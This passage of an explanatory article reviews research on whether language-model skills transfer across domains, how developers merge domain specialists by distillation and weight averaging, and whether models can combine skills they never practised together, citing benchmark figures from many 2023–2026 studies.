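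In the larger comparison in the same study, the specialist did better at its own task. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained from the same 32-billion-weight base with a focus on mathematics, scored 47.5 on AIME, against 34.9 for the final Guru model. But on Zebra, a test of logic-grid puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5, against Guru's 45.2.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that training a model on mathematics improved its puzzle-solving but weakened its programming. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either DeepScaleR, a broad collection of mathematics problems, or CountDown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The average on two puzzle tests rose from 9.1% to 24.1% with DeepScaleR and to 21.1% with CountDown. The average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6% with DeepScaleR and to 29.6% with CountDown.

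In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. Scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 25.7 points after training on mathematics, 24.2 after logic, 20.8 after science and 18.2 after puzzles. Transfer to logic was weak. Training on logic raised the logic test score by 76.6 points, while training on the other subjects raised it by between 3.6 and 12.8.

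### What the model learns when a subject transfers

The logic problems in that experiment were "knights and knaves" puzzles, where the solver works out who is lying. They contain no algebra or geometry, yet they improved the model's results in mathematics almost as much as the mathematics problems did. The model probably already knew the mathematics from pretraining and learned to use it better, for example by working through a problem to the end and stating the answer in a form the marking program accepts.

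The starting scores support this. Before training, the model scored between 8% and 11% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Guessing every answer would score about 25%, so the model's low scores suggest that many of its answers were unusable, regardless of how much science it knew. Its GPQA scores later rose by 9 to 27 points, and some of that improvement must have come from giving usable answers more often.

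The puzzle gains that Li and colleagues reported look similar. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.3% on Zebra. Training it on code alone raised this to 31.2%, but the version already tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5% without any of this training. When that tuned version trained on mathematics, its Zebra score fell slightly, to between 29% and 30%, but its score on knights and knaves rose from 10.1% to about 25%, so some of the transfer to puzzles seems to be real.

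Answer format may also explain part of the drop in programming scores. HumanEval and MBPP both test short programs, but DeepScaleR training raised the base version's score on HumanEval from 70.1% to 82.0% and lowered its score on MBPP from 64.8% to 39.2%. A loss of programming skill should have lowered both. In the tuned version, the average programming score fell by only 7.1 points with DeepScaleR and 2.3 with CountDown.

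But transfer involves more than format. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,024 attempts at each problem in a task called BoxNet. Training on mathematics raised the share of problems it solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Format alone probably doesn't account for the difference, because in that many attempts even the model without the mathematics training should produce a few usable answers by chance. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes transfer at a larger scale, in a model with 309 billion weights from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It reports that training the model as a programming agent in about 120,000 software environments also improved its mathematics and general reasoning. The model had already been tuned to follow instructions before that training.

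The October 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues also shows that transfer depends heavily on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, the two models moved in opposite directions. (Gemma had already had instruction tuning and Qwen had not, so the difference may come from that and not from the model family.)

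They explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training on one subject makes the model favour the strategies that work there, and this preference carries over to other subjects. In an idealised version of their model, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the strategies that training favours on a new problem and $\mathcal{M}$ the strategies that actually work on it. If $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities with which the untrained model chooses each strategy, the trained model chooses one that works with probability

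$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})} .$$

Suppose an untrained model uses algebra on 50% of its attempts, a systematic search on 30% and a diagram on 20%, and training eliminates diagrams while keeping the ratio of algebra to search the same. If only search solves a new problem, the chance that the model chooses it rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only a diagram solves it, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help one model and hurt another, depending on how often each used the method that works before training.

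Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training to check whether training changes its strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. The untrained model may already have been capable of these strategies, since one it uses 2% of the time has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

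So training in one subject can improve performance in another, consistent with the combination argument, but a good part of the improvement comes from drawing out what the model had already learned in pretraining. The Guru results also fit this explanation, since the subjects that gained most were probably the most common in the base model's pretraining data.

### Losing one skill while learning another

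When two subjects share weights, training in one can also undo training in the other. Yang and colleagues measured this by training the same model on one subject and then on a second. After science training, it scored 38.3% on science. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, a loss of 12.9 points. With mathematics first and science second, the science score was 40.8%, slightly better than with science alone. With three subjects, the order made an even larger difference, and mixing them avoided most of the damage:

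| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The top row shows what is in effect a collection of three specialists built from one base model, and the bottom row shows a single general model. The general model scored 7 points higher in logic, a clear difference on a test of 700 questions, but the differences in mathematics and science are small enough to be chance. Sharing weights therefore helped overall in this case, though a developer who had chosen the worst order would have concluded the opposite.

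Guru provides another example of training in one subject harming performance in another. Training on mostly hard mathematics, rather than mathematics of mixed difficulty, raised the score on AIME by 5.9 points but lowered it by 9.2 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

### How developers merge specialists into one model

In 2026 several developers responded to such conflicts by training on each subject separately and then combining the results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure. The larger model has 1.6 trillion weights.

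DeepSeek first pretrained a base model on more than 32 trillion tokens. It then made copies and turned each into a specialist in one domain, such as mathematics, programming, following instructions or working as an agent. It trained each copy on good examples from its domain, then applied GRPO with rewards designed for that domain. This produced more than ten specialists with separate weights.

DeepSeek then joined them by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of others, the teachers. The student writes its own answer to a problem. At each token, the relevant teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The quantity it reduces is

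$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_E(y)} .$$

$\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi_{E_i}$ gives those of teacher $i$. $w_i$ is the weight DeepSeek assigns to that teacher, and $y$ runs over every possible next token. If the student gives two words 50% each and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 0.22. It is zero when their probabilities match.

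Because the student writes the text, the teacher corrects mistakes the student actually makes. The teacher also gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole answer. DeepSeek had previously included a stage that trained one model on all domains by reinforcement learning. It replaced that stage with this method, which it says largely avoids the loss of performance common with the earlier approach.

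MiMo-V2-Flash was built in much the same way. Its developers describe the problem as a "see-saw", in which improving one skill makes others worse. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a 314-billion-weight model from Motif Technologies, describes seven teachers that started from one general checkpoint. Six learned by reinforcement learning, and the seventh, for software engineering, from examples.

Specialists that come from one base model can also be combined with less computation by averaging their weights. This involves subtracting the base model's weights from each specialist's, averaging the differences and adding the average back to the base. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) restricts this method to teachers that share the student's lineage. Two networks trained from different random starting points are unlikely to use the same weight for the same purpose, so their average would usually be useless.

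### How merged models compare with their teachers

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores before and after distillation. On seven benchmarks, the best teacher was a different model from the student. After distillation, the student beat that teacher on five of them, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and trailed it by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, the student scored 45.4 and the teacher 51.7. The student's creative writing score also fell 3.9 points during distillation.

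The student's small wins may not come from the teachers. MiMo's developers normally combined the teachers' feedback with ordinary rewards for correct answers, so the student could learn skills that no teacher had. Several of the margins are also too small to be strong evidence of a real difference.

Researchers have also run smaller, simpler experiments. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five specialists in image tasks, such as reading documents and finding buttons on a screen. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, merged a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist, both made from the open model Olmo 3 7B. *P²-MOPD* (2026) compares several ways of merging specialists in four domains, at two model sizes.

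The table below gives averages for each case. The specialist column uses the best specialist for each benchmark or domain, and the last column shows how much the merged model kept of the specialists' improvement over the starting model.

| Source | Starting model | Specialists | Merged model | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, seven benchmarks | 74.7 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 91% |
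| Chang and colleagues, five domains | 58.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 91% |
| Yang and colleagues, seven benchmarks | 31.6 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 94% |
| *P²-MOPD*, plain distillation, first size | 53.9 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 69% |
| *P²-MOPD*, plain distillation, second size | 38.1 | 59.7 | 40.4 | 11% |
| *P²-MOPD*, better starting point, second size | 38.1 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 86% |

A merged model can thus nearly match a set of specialists, but on average it scores slightly below the best of them at each task. The method can also fail badly, as in the fifth row, where the student's score in one domain fell from 44.1 to 5.2.

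Much of the merging needs no training. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, averaging the weights of the five specialists raised the score from 58.1 to 67.6, and a short distillation added another 2.2 points. The averaged model scored higher than a single model trained on pooled examples from all the domains, which scored 65.9. But two of the five specialists had started from models trained on several domains, so the specialists weren't entirely separate.

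Yang and colleagues did without distillation altogether. A network layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$. For each layer, they computed the one table that best reproduces the outputs of both specialists, each on the inputs it typically receives:

$$W_\star = \arg\min_W \sum_{d} w_d \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu_d} \lVert Wx - W_d x \rVert^2 .$$

$W_d$ is specialist $d$'s table, $\mu_d$ describes the inputs that reach that layer when the specialist processes its own answers, and $w_d$ is the importance of its domain. This equation has an exact solution. If the two specialists' inputs to a layer have no directions in common, one table can reproduce both perfectly, and conflicts arise only where the inputs overlap. The fused model averaged 61.1%, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the programming specialist, because each specialist was weak in the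 other's subject. On AIME 2025, the fused model scored 38.3%, below the mathematics specialist's 43.3%.

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a student model with 8 billion weights clearly overtook all four of the specialists that taught it, which had 4 billion weights each. The student learned from rewards for correct answers, and the teachers only strengthened the part of each update that lay along the direction in which their own training had changed them. The student reached the teachers' level with 55% fewer updates than reinforcement learning on the mixed domains needed. But it was twice their size and was rewarded for correct answers independently of them, so its lead doesn't show that the four skills improved one another.

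### Losses outside the distillation data

Benchmarks close to the training data may overstate a merged model's ability. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested student models made from Qwen3-8B on problems like and unlike those used for distillation. On similar problems, the students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores. On harder mathematics competitions, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from. They also trailed the best teacher by 18% to 24% on tasks that needed two of the trained skills at once.

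Most of the loss in mathematics occurred before merging. The specialists, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single set of problems, had already lost 11.4 points on the harder competitions, and students distilled from just one specialist lost 8.6. Students distilled from two or three specialists lost 11.2 points, less than the 15.7 lost by models trained jointly on the same mixtures by reinforcement learning.

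Part of the specialists' loss comes from how Wang and colleagues grouped the tests. They counted a mathematics test as similar to the training data if every specialist kept at least 97% of the original model's score on it, and as different otherwise, so the specialists were bound to look worse on the second group. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, they used the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which is better than the student at most of the tests, including the hard competitions. The student nearly matched the teacher on easy problems but ended 3 points below its starting level on the hard ones.

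The cause seems to be narrow data. One of the training sets was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but Qwen3-8B could already solve about 66% of the problems in AIME 2025. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the GSM8K problems with more varied ones and kept the stronger teacher, the student scored above its starting level on all five tests. Commercial developers distil on much broader data, so their models may lose less.

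### A compressed collection or a common origin

A model like DeepSeek-V4 could be seen as a compressed collection of specialists. Its developers trained the skills separately, and the final distillation stage rewards the student for copying each specialist in that specialist's own domain. Nothing in that objective rewards it for connecting two domains. The merged models in the table keep most of what the specialists learned and add little to it, as one would expect of a compressed copy. On this view, the precedent argument is right about the skills added after pretraining, which merely share a network.

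But these specialists are less separate than Stockfish and AlphaFold, because each began as a copy of a model that had learned from trillions of tokens on many subjects, and specialising changes that model little. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the weights of their Olmo specialists by about one step in the 16-bit number format that stores them. The specialists also improved outside their own subjects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, from 45.7% to 71.3%, and reinforcement learning on code alone raised the score on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 85.6%.

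The best evidence that a common origin matters comes from Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*. They distilled student models from teachers that shared the student's base model and from teachers that did not. When the base was shared, a student trained only on mathematics problems came close to the teacher's level in programming too, and students trained on programming or science came close to it in mathematics. Students with a different base from the teacher's improved mainly on the kind of problem they had trained on.

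A stronger teacher with a different base could produce a weaker student. Light-R1-14B was clearly better at mathematics than Polaris-7B, but a student that shared its base with Polaris learned more from Polaris. During training, that student's 16 most likely next tokens increasingly matched those of Polaris. With teachers from a different base, this overlap stayed flat or fell. Students learned as much from problems the teacher never solved as from problems it always solved, so they were apparently learning its way of reasoning rather than its answers.

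This broad influence makes merging hard to control. In one run, Li and colleagues assigned Light-R1-14B to teach mathematics and Polaris-7B to teach science and instruction-following. Giving the mathematics teacher a larger share of the problems made the student worse at mathematics on all four tests. Polaris was also good at mathematics, and its influence spread well beyond the problems assigned to it. A science teacher could not have affected the student's mathematics in this way if the merged model kept its skills separate.

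The results fit the idea that the skills share a common origin better than the idea that the model is a compressed collection of specialists. They also weaken one version of the combination argument, which requires a model to learn its skills together. Developers can train the last and most specialised part of each skill in a separate copy and, when the method works well, lose only about a tenth of the improvement when they join the copies. The skills seem to need a shared base model, which a collection of specialists made from one base also has.

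None of these experiments merged systems that were narrow from the start. This kind of distillation compares probabilities over a shared vocabulary of tokens, and Stockfish and AlphaFold do not share one. Li and colleagues' teachers with a different base transferred poorly, even though they too were language models descended from Qwen models.

Merging could still matter for growth. MiMo's developers suggest training the next round of specialists from copies of the merged model. The next programming specialist would then start with what the last mathematics specialist had learned. If each round needs less training than the one before to make the same progress, the cycle passes the growth test.

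## Whether a model can combine skills it never practised together

Wang and colleagues' distilled student models did clearly worse than the best specialist on tasks that needed two trained skills at once. The combination argument depends on models doing better than this, because its third premise is that a model can join skills it learned separately.

A developer cannot train a model on every combination of skills. A thousand skills make 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 triples and more than 41 billion sets of four. Training might cover many of the pairs but only a small fraction of the larger sets. So if a model succeeds on large sets drawn at random, it must usually be combining skills that never appeared together in its training.

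### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned this counting argument into a test. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. They then drew *k* skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a few sentences on the topic that showed all the skills. One request was for three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 showed all four skills by writing about a boastful duellist, but it used four sentences and corrected the length when asked to check its answer. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for requests with four skills.

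The lists allow about 79 million sets of five skills, or 7.9 billion once each set is paired with a topic. Most models of 2023 struggled to combine three skills, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers, and most of its correct six-skill answers, used a mix of skills and topic that was absent from its training text. They based this estimate on how often the skills and topics occur in ordinary text, because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data.

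The test grew out of a theory that Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal published the same year. They assumed that each piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills. If so, a model that gets better at predicting text must also get better at combining skills, including in the many combinations that its training text never contained. Roughly, a model ten times larger can combine twice as many skills. Real text is less random. Metaphor and irony often occur together, but chemistry and patent law rarely do, and the argument depends most on the rare pairings.

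*Skill-Mix* inspired attempts to teach combination directly. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on successful texts that combined one, two or three skills, then tested it on skills left out of that training. Small models can learn to combine skills this way and to generalise, according to the summary by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*

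These texts combine skills only loosely, since a sentence can have a metaphor in one half and a red herring in the other. In the patent dispute, the result of one skill determines how to use the other. Later experiments mostly study this chained kind of combination. Their results depend on whether the model has to combine the skills before writing anything, can write out its working, or has to learn the skills from examples in its context.

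### Joining facts in a single pass

A language model produces each token by passing its input once through all its layers. If it has to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, it must combine any skills or facts inside the network. Researchers usually test this with the simplest case, two linked facts. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires the model to find that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

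Success on such questions can be misleading if the linked facts often appear together in the training text, as Dallas, Texas and Austin do. To rule this out, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their earlier training.

Newer models do better at combining facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions linking facts that rarely occur together, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

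| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four linked facts, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers 1 to 300. These numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, and they raised Gemini's score on questions linking two facts from 46% to 60%. Gemini's figures may be somewhat too high, because users cannot switch off its reasoning and Greenblatt had to use a workaround. Opus 4 also did better than the later Opus 4.5, so progress has been uneven.

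In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer network from scratch to find out why joining facts fails. They taught it invented facts individually and also taught it some of them in joined pairs. Suppose the facts are "Ana's teacher is Ben" and "Ben lives in Cork", and the question is where Ana's teacher lives. The network could answer if "Ben lives in Cork" had been the final step in another joined question during training. If it had learned that fact only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained it.

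The lower layers worked out "Ben" in both cases. The problem was in the upper layers, which had to get from Ben to Cork. When the network learns "Ben lives in Cork" as a separate fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the input twice through the same four layers, so the second lookup could use what the layers had learned for the first.

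That fix may be limited. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, asked questions whose linking entity (Ben, in the example) never appeared in a joined training question. A looped network of this general kind answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built networks that pass the linking entity to the second loop in the same form as a word in the input. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined.

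Larger networks trained on ordinary text can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. The best networks, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that more extensive training helps, but a network can contain two facts without being able to use them together.

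### Written working and accumulated errors

A model that can write out its working avoids much of this problem. Once it has written "Tesla died at 86", the number is part of the input, and the model needs only one lookup to find element 86. Zhang and Chen's networks do something similar internally when they pass on the linking entity as a word.

The drawback is that each written step can go wrong. If a problem takes *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting every step right is $p^n$. At 95% per step, all ten steps of a ten-step problem succeed only about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. At 99% per step, they succeed about 90% of the time. Models can check their work and recover from some errors, so the formula is only a baseline.

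Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, measured how much accuracy dropped when they chained pairs of mathematics problems. For example, if the answer to one problem is 7 and the other problem contains the number 1, they replace the 1 with "6 less than" the first answer. Accuracy fell by 19.7 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and by 15.4 points for the same model after further reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. The extra training raised accuracy by 2.3 points on single problems and by 6.6 on chained pairs. If errors on the two problems were independent, a gain of 2.3 points on single problems should add at most 4.6 on pairs. The model may therefore have learned something about chaining from ordinary problems, although a difference this small could be noise.

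Accuracy can also fall when the tasks are unrelated, so that an error in one cannot spread to the next. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several unrelated ones into a single prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points when the prompt contained ten questions from the science test GPQA-Diamond.

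The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when there are more of them. Across most of the models and datasets, the reasoning per question fell roughly as a power of the number of questions *k*, typically about $k^{-0.54}$. At that rate, each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Models can still answer easy questions with less reasoning, but they start to fail on questions that need long reasoning. A model might similarly fail on a problem that needs two difficult skills because it does too little reasoning for each.

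The effect was small for Opus 5 at moderate loads. On GPQA questions that had not been selected as ones it could already answer, it scored 88.7% with six questions per prompt and 89.5% with one.

Frontier models have more trouble when the parts depend on each other over a long task. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, on phone tasks of increasing difficulty. The models could often complete parts of workflows that spanned several apps, but struggled to meet all the requirements in one attempt. Opus 4.7 had the highest average score on these workflows, at about 45, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at about 44.

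### Skills first shown in the context

Combining skills is harder when a model also has to learn them from the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this with 12 open models and nine tasks that each combined simpler ones. In one task, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign meant "swap the two words". The prompt contained examples of each operation separately and, in most versions, a few examples of both together. Given "\* Rich Humble #", the model should answer "Proud Poor".

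More examples of the joined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the separate operations usually reduced it. When Liu and colleagues increased the separate examples from 2 to 30 per operation, the average accuracy of the model Llama-13B fell by 7.5 points. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and more examples of an operation made them more likely to perform it alone. They apparently matched the question to whichever examples it resembled, rather than treating it as a combination of both operations.

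Adding intermediate results to the joined examples did not reliably help, because the models could still assign an operation to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each separate example as a joined example with a step missing, which showed where each operation belonged. The models evidently had the information they needed but failed to fit the parts together.

Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested date from 2023, and even the newest, such as Llama 3.3 and the distilled DeepSeek models, are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Greenblatt ran a related test on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt contained a table for each step, such as Nobel Prize winners by year, and the model had to follow a chain through the tables without writing out its intermediate steps. When the question and tables were repeated in the prompt, it made no errors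 on chains of two or three steps and scored above 75% on chains of four.

This shows that a frontier model can chain information it has just read. But looking up an entry in a table is easier than inferring an operation from examples and deciding when to use it. The wording of the question also indicated which tables Opus 4.5 should use and in what order, whereas Liu and colleagues' models had to work this out and failed.

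### Practising skills separately or together

If models often fail to recognise that a problem calls for two skills, developers can try to train them to do so. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tasks involved data structures (ways of organising data, such as a list or a tree). One copy of the model practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of a list. The other practised sequences of operations, each applied to the result of the one before.

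Practising single operations made the model better at those operations but did little for sequences. Practising sequences made it much better at sequences and generally helped with single operations about as much as practising those directly. The gap between the two approaches on sequences was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions, and larger still on a task where the model had to work along several branches and merge the results. On that task, the score of the copy trained on single operations fell almost to zero as the problems got longer. He and colleagues found the same pattern on the mixed sequences with an OLMo model and a Llama model.

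The two copies trained for the same number of steps, but the copy that practised sequences got more practice per problem because each sequence contains several operations. This extra practice can't explain the result on the branching task, where every version of the model was already close to perfect on the single operations.

He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to accumulated errors. They also point out that a model practising single operations always starts from a state given in the problem, whereas in a sequence, every operation after the first starts from a state the model itself produced. The model may never have encountered such states in practice.

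*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two together. Having the skills in one network was not enough for models to combine them reliably in any of these experiments. If a developer only trains each skill separately, the precedent argument describes the result fairly accurately, since each skill largely stays confined to its own kind of problem.

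### Learning to join, and using it elsewhere

The combination argument would regain much of its strength if a model could learn to combine some skills and then combine others without further training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what each one did from its name.

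The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. They then trained copies of it further, either on single functions or on nested pairs, in which one function's output is the other's input. They tested the copies on functions that were not in this second stage of training. They tried both reinforcement learning and a method in which the model imitates its own correct solutions.

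| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions to pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% |

The copy trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If it could combine them freely and its errors were independent, it would have scored about 81% on pairs and 73% on triples. Its actual scores were far lower, so accumulated errors on single functions cannot be the main reason for its low scores. More than half of its errors on triples came from ignoring that the functions were nested. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated that error, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying individual functions.

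Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the ability to combine skills carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. They taught the model basic Countdown skills, but all its reinforcement learning used the string functions. Its score on puzzles with three numbers was about 17% with no reinforcement learning, about 20% after practice on single string functions, and 35% after practice that included pairs. A copy that practised pairs of string functions but never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

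So learning to join strings helped the model join steps in arithmetic, as long as it already had the arithmetic skills. The gains were still limited. The model scored only about 6% on puzzles with four numbers, though the other copies scored close to zero.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models directly on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Within 32 attempts, the models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers, depending on model size, and 41% to 45% of puzzles with six. The researchers also removed one solution pattern, $A/B + C$, and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles, but the smallest model still learned to produce them. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

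Some patterns remained difficult. To write $A/(B - C/D)$, a model has to commit to dividing by the expression in brackets before it has worked out what that expression will be. When the smallest model gave answers of this kind, with one number divided by a combination of three others, 61% were right, compared with 88% when it divided one pair by another. The gap was smaller for larger models. So combining skills can be hard even for a model that has mastered the individual steps, because it requires planning ahead.

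The type of task matters too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate objects in moving boxes. Its score on untrained combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, rose from close to zero to between 60% and 70%. This is much better than the *OMEGA* results in mathematics. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the program for a combination can simply merge the parts, whereas the mathematics problems require a new line of reasoning. The model still scored near zero on simulations that needed a qualitatively new solution.

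Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces anything new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or either way, then applied reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. The versions that knew one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, while those that knew both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. No new method appeared, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly selects and refines what earlier training supplied.

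*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a contrary result, using an artificial language for which the experimenters knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts. The two findings are compatible if the individual steps come from earlier training and reinforcement learning adds a reliable way to link them. For the combination argument to hold, only the linking has to be new.

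The training method also seems to matter more than knowledge of the facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers with one trained to imitate such a model's written reasoning. The two scored equally well on individual facts, but the imitation-trained model scored 47 points lower on combining them. The comparison is correlational, though it agrees with the poor results Yuan and colleagues got from imitation.

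### Where the practice problems come from

Training a model to combine skills requires problems that use several at once. These are scarcer than problems in a single subject, but developers can make some automatically. Xu and colleagues used their chained mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Compared with training on the original problems, this raised the average score on four hard mathematics tests from 16.6% to 20.2% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 25.7% to 31.8% for one with 14 billion.

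A model with 30 billion weights gained the most, rising from 15.5% to 29.8%. But after training on the original problems, it had scored well below the 14-billion-weight model, so part of the gain may reflect an unusually poor baseline. Xu and colleagues also chained physics problems to mathematics problems. This worked better than mixing the two sets or training on them in turn, which is some evidence that a model learns more from problems that connect two subjects than from separate problems in each.

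A model could also produce its own training answers. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small networks solve the parts of a problem, joined the solutions by a fixed rule, and trained the networks on the results. One network learned to find routes through single rooms of a grid, then trained on routes through several rooms assembled from its own single-room answers. Another started with additions of up to seven digits and progressed to 23 digits.

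A small weakness in a basic skill can become a large one when a task combines skills. A network that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% averaged 19.4%. If each room were an independent step at the starting accuracy, those averages would be about 96% and 25%.

The joining rule could also fail when every part was correct. For example, adding numbers in blocks gives the wrong total if a digit carries from one block to the next. Shin and colleagues knew when the rule would fail, so they could discard such examples. They had also decided how to divide each problem, which is much easier with a grid of rooms than with a legal dispute about chemistry. Still, a short period of this training helped later reinforcement learning on tasks where the model had almost never found a right answer by trial and error.

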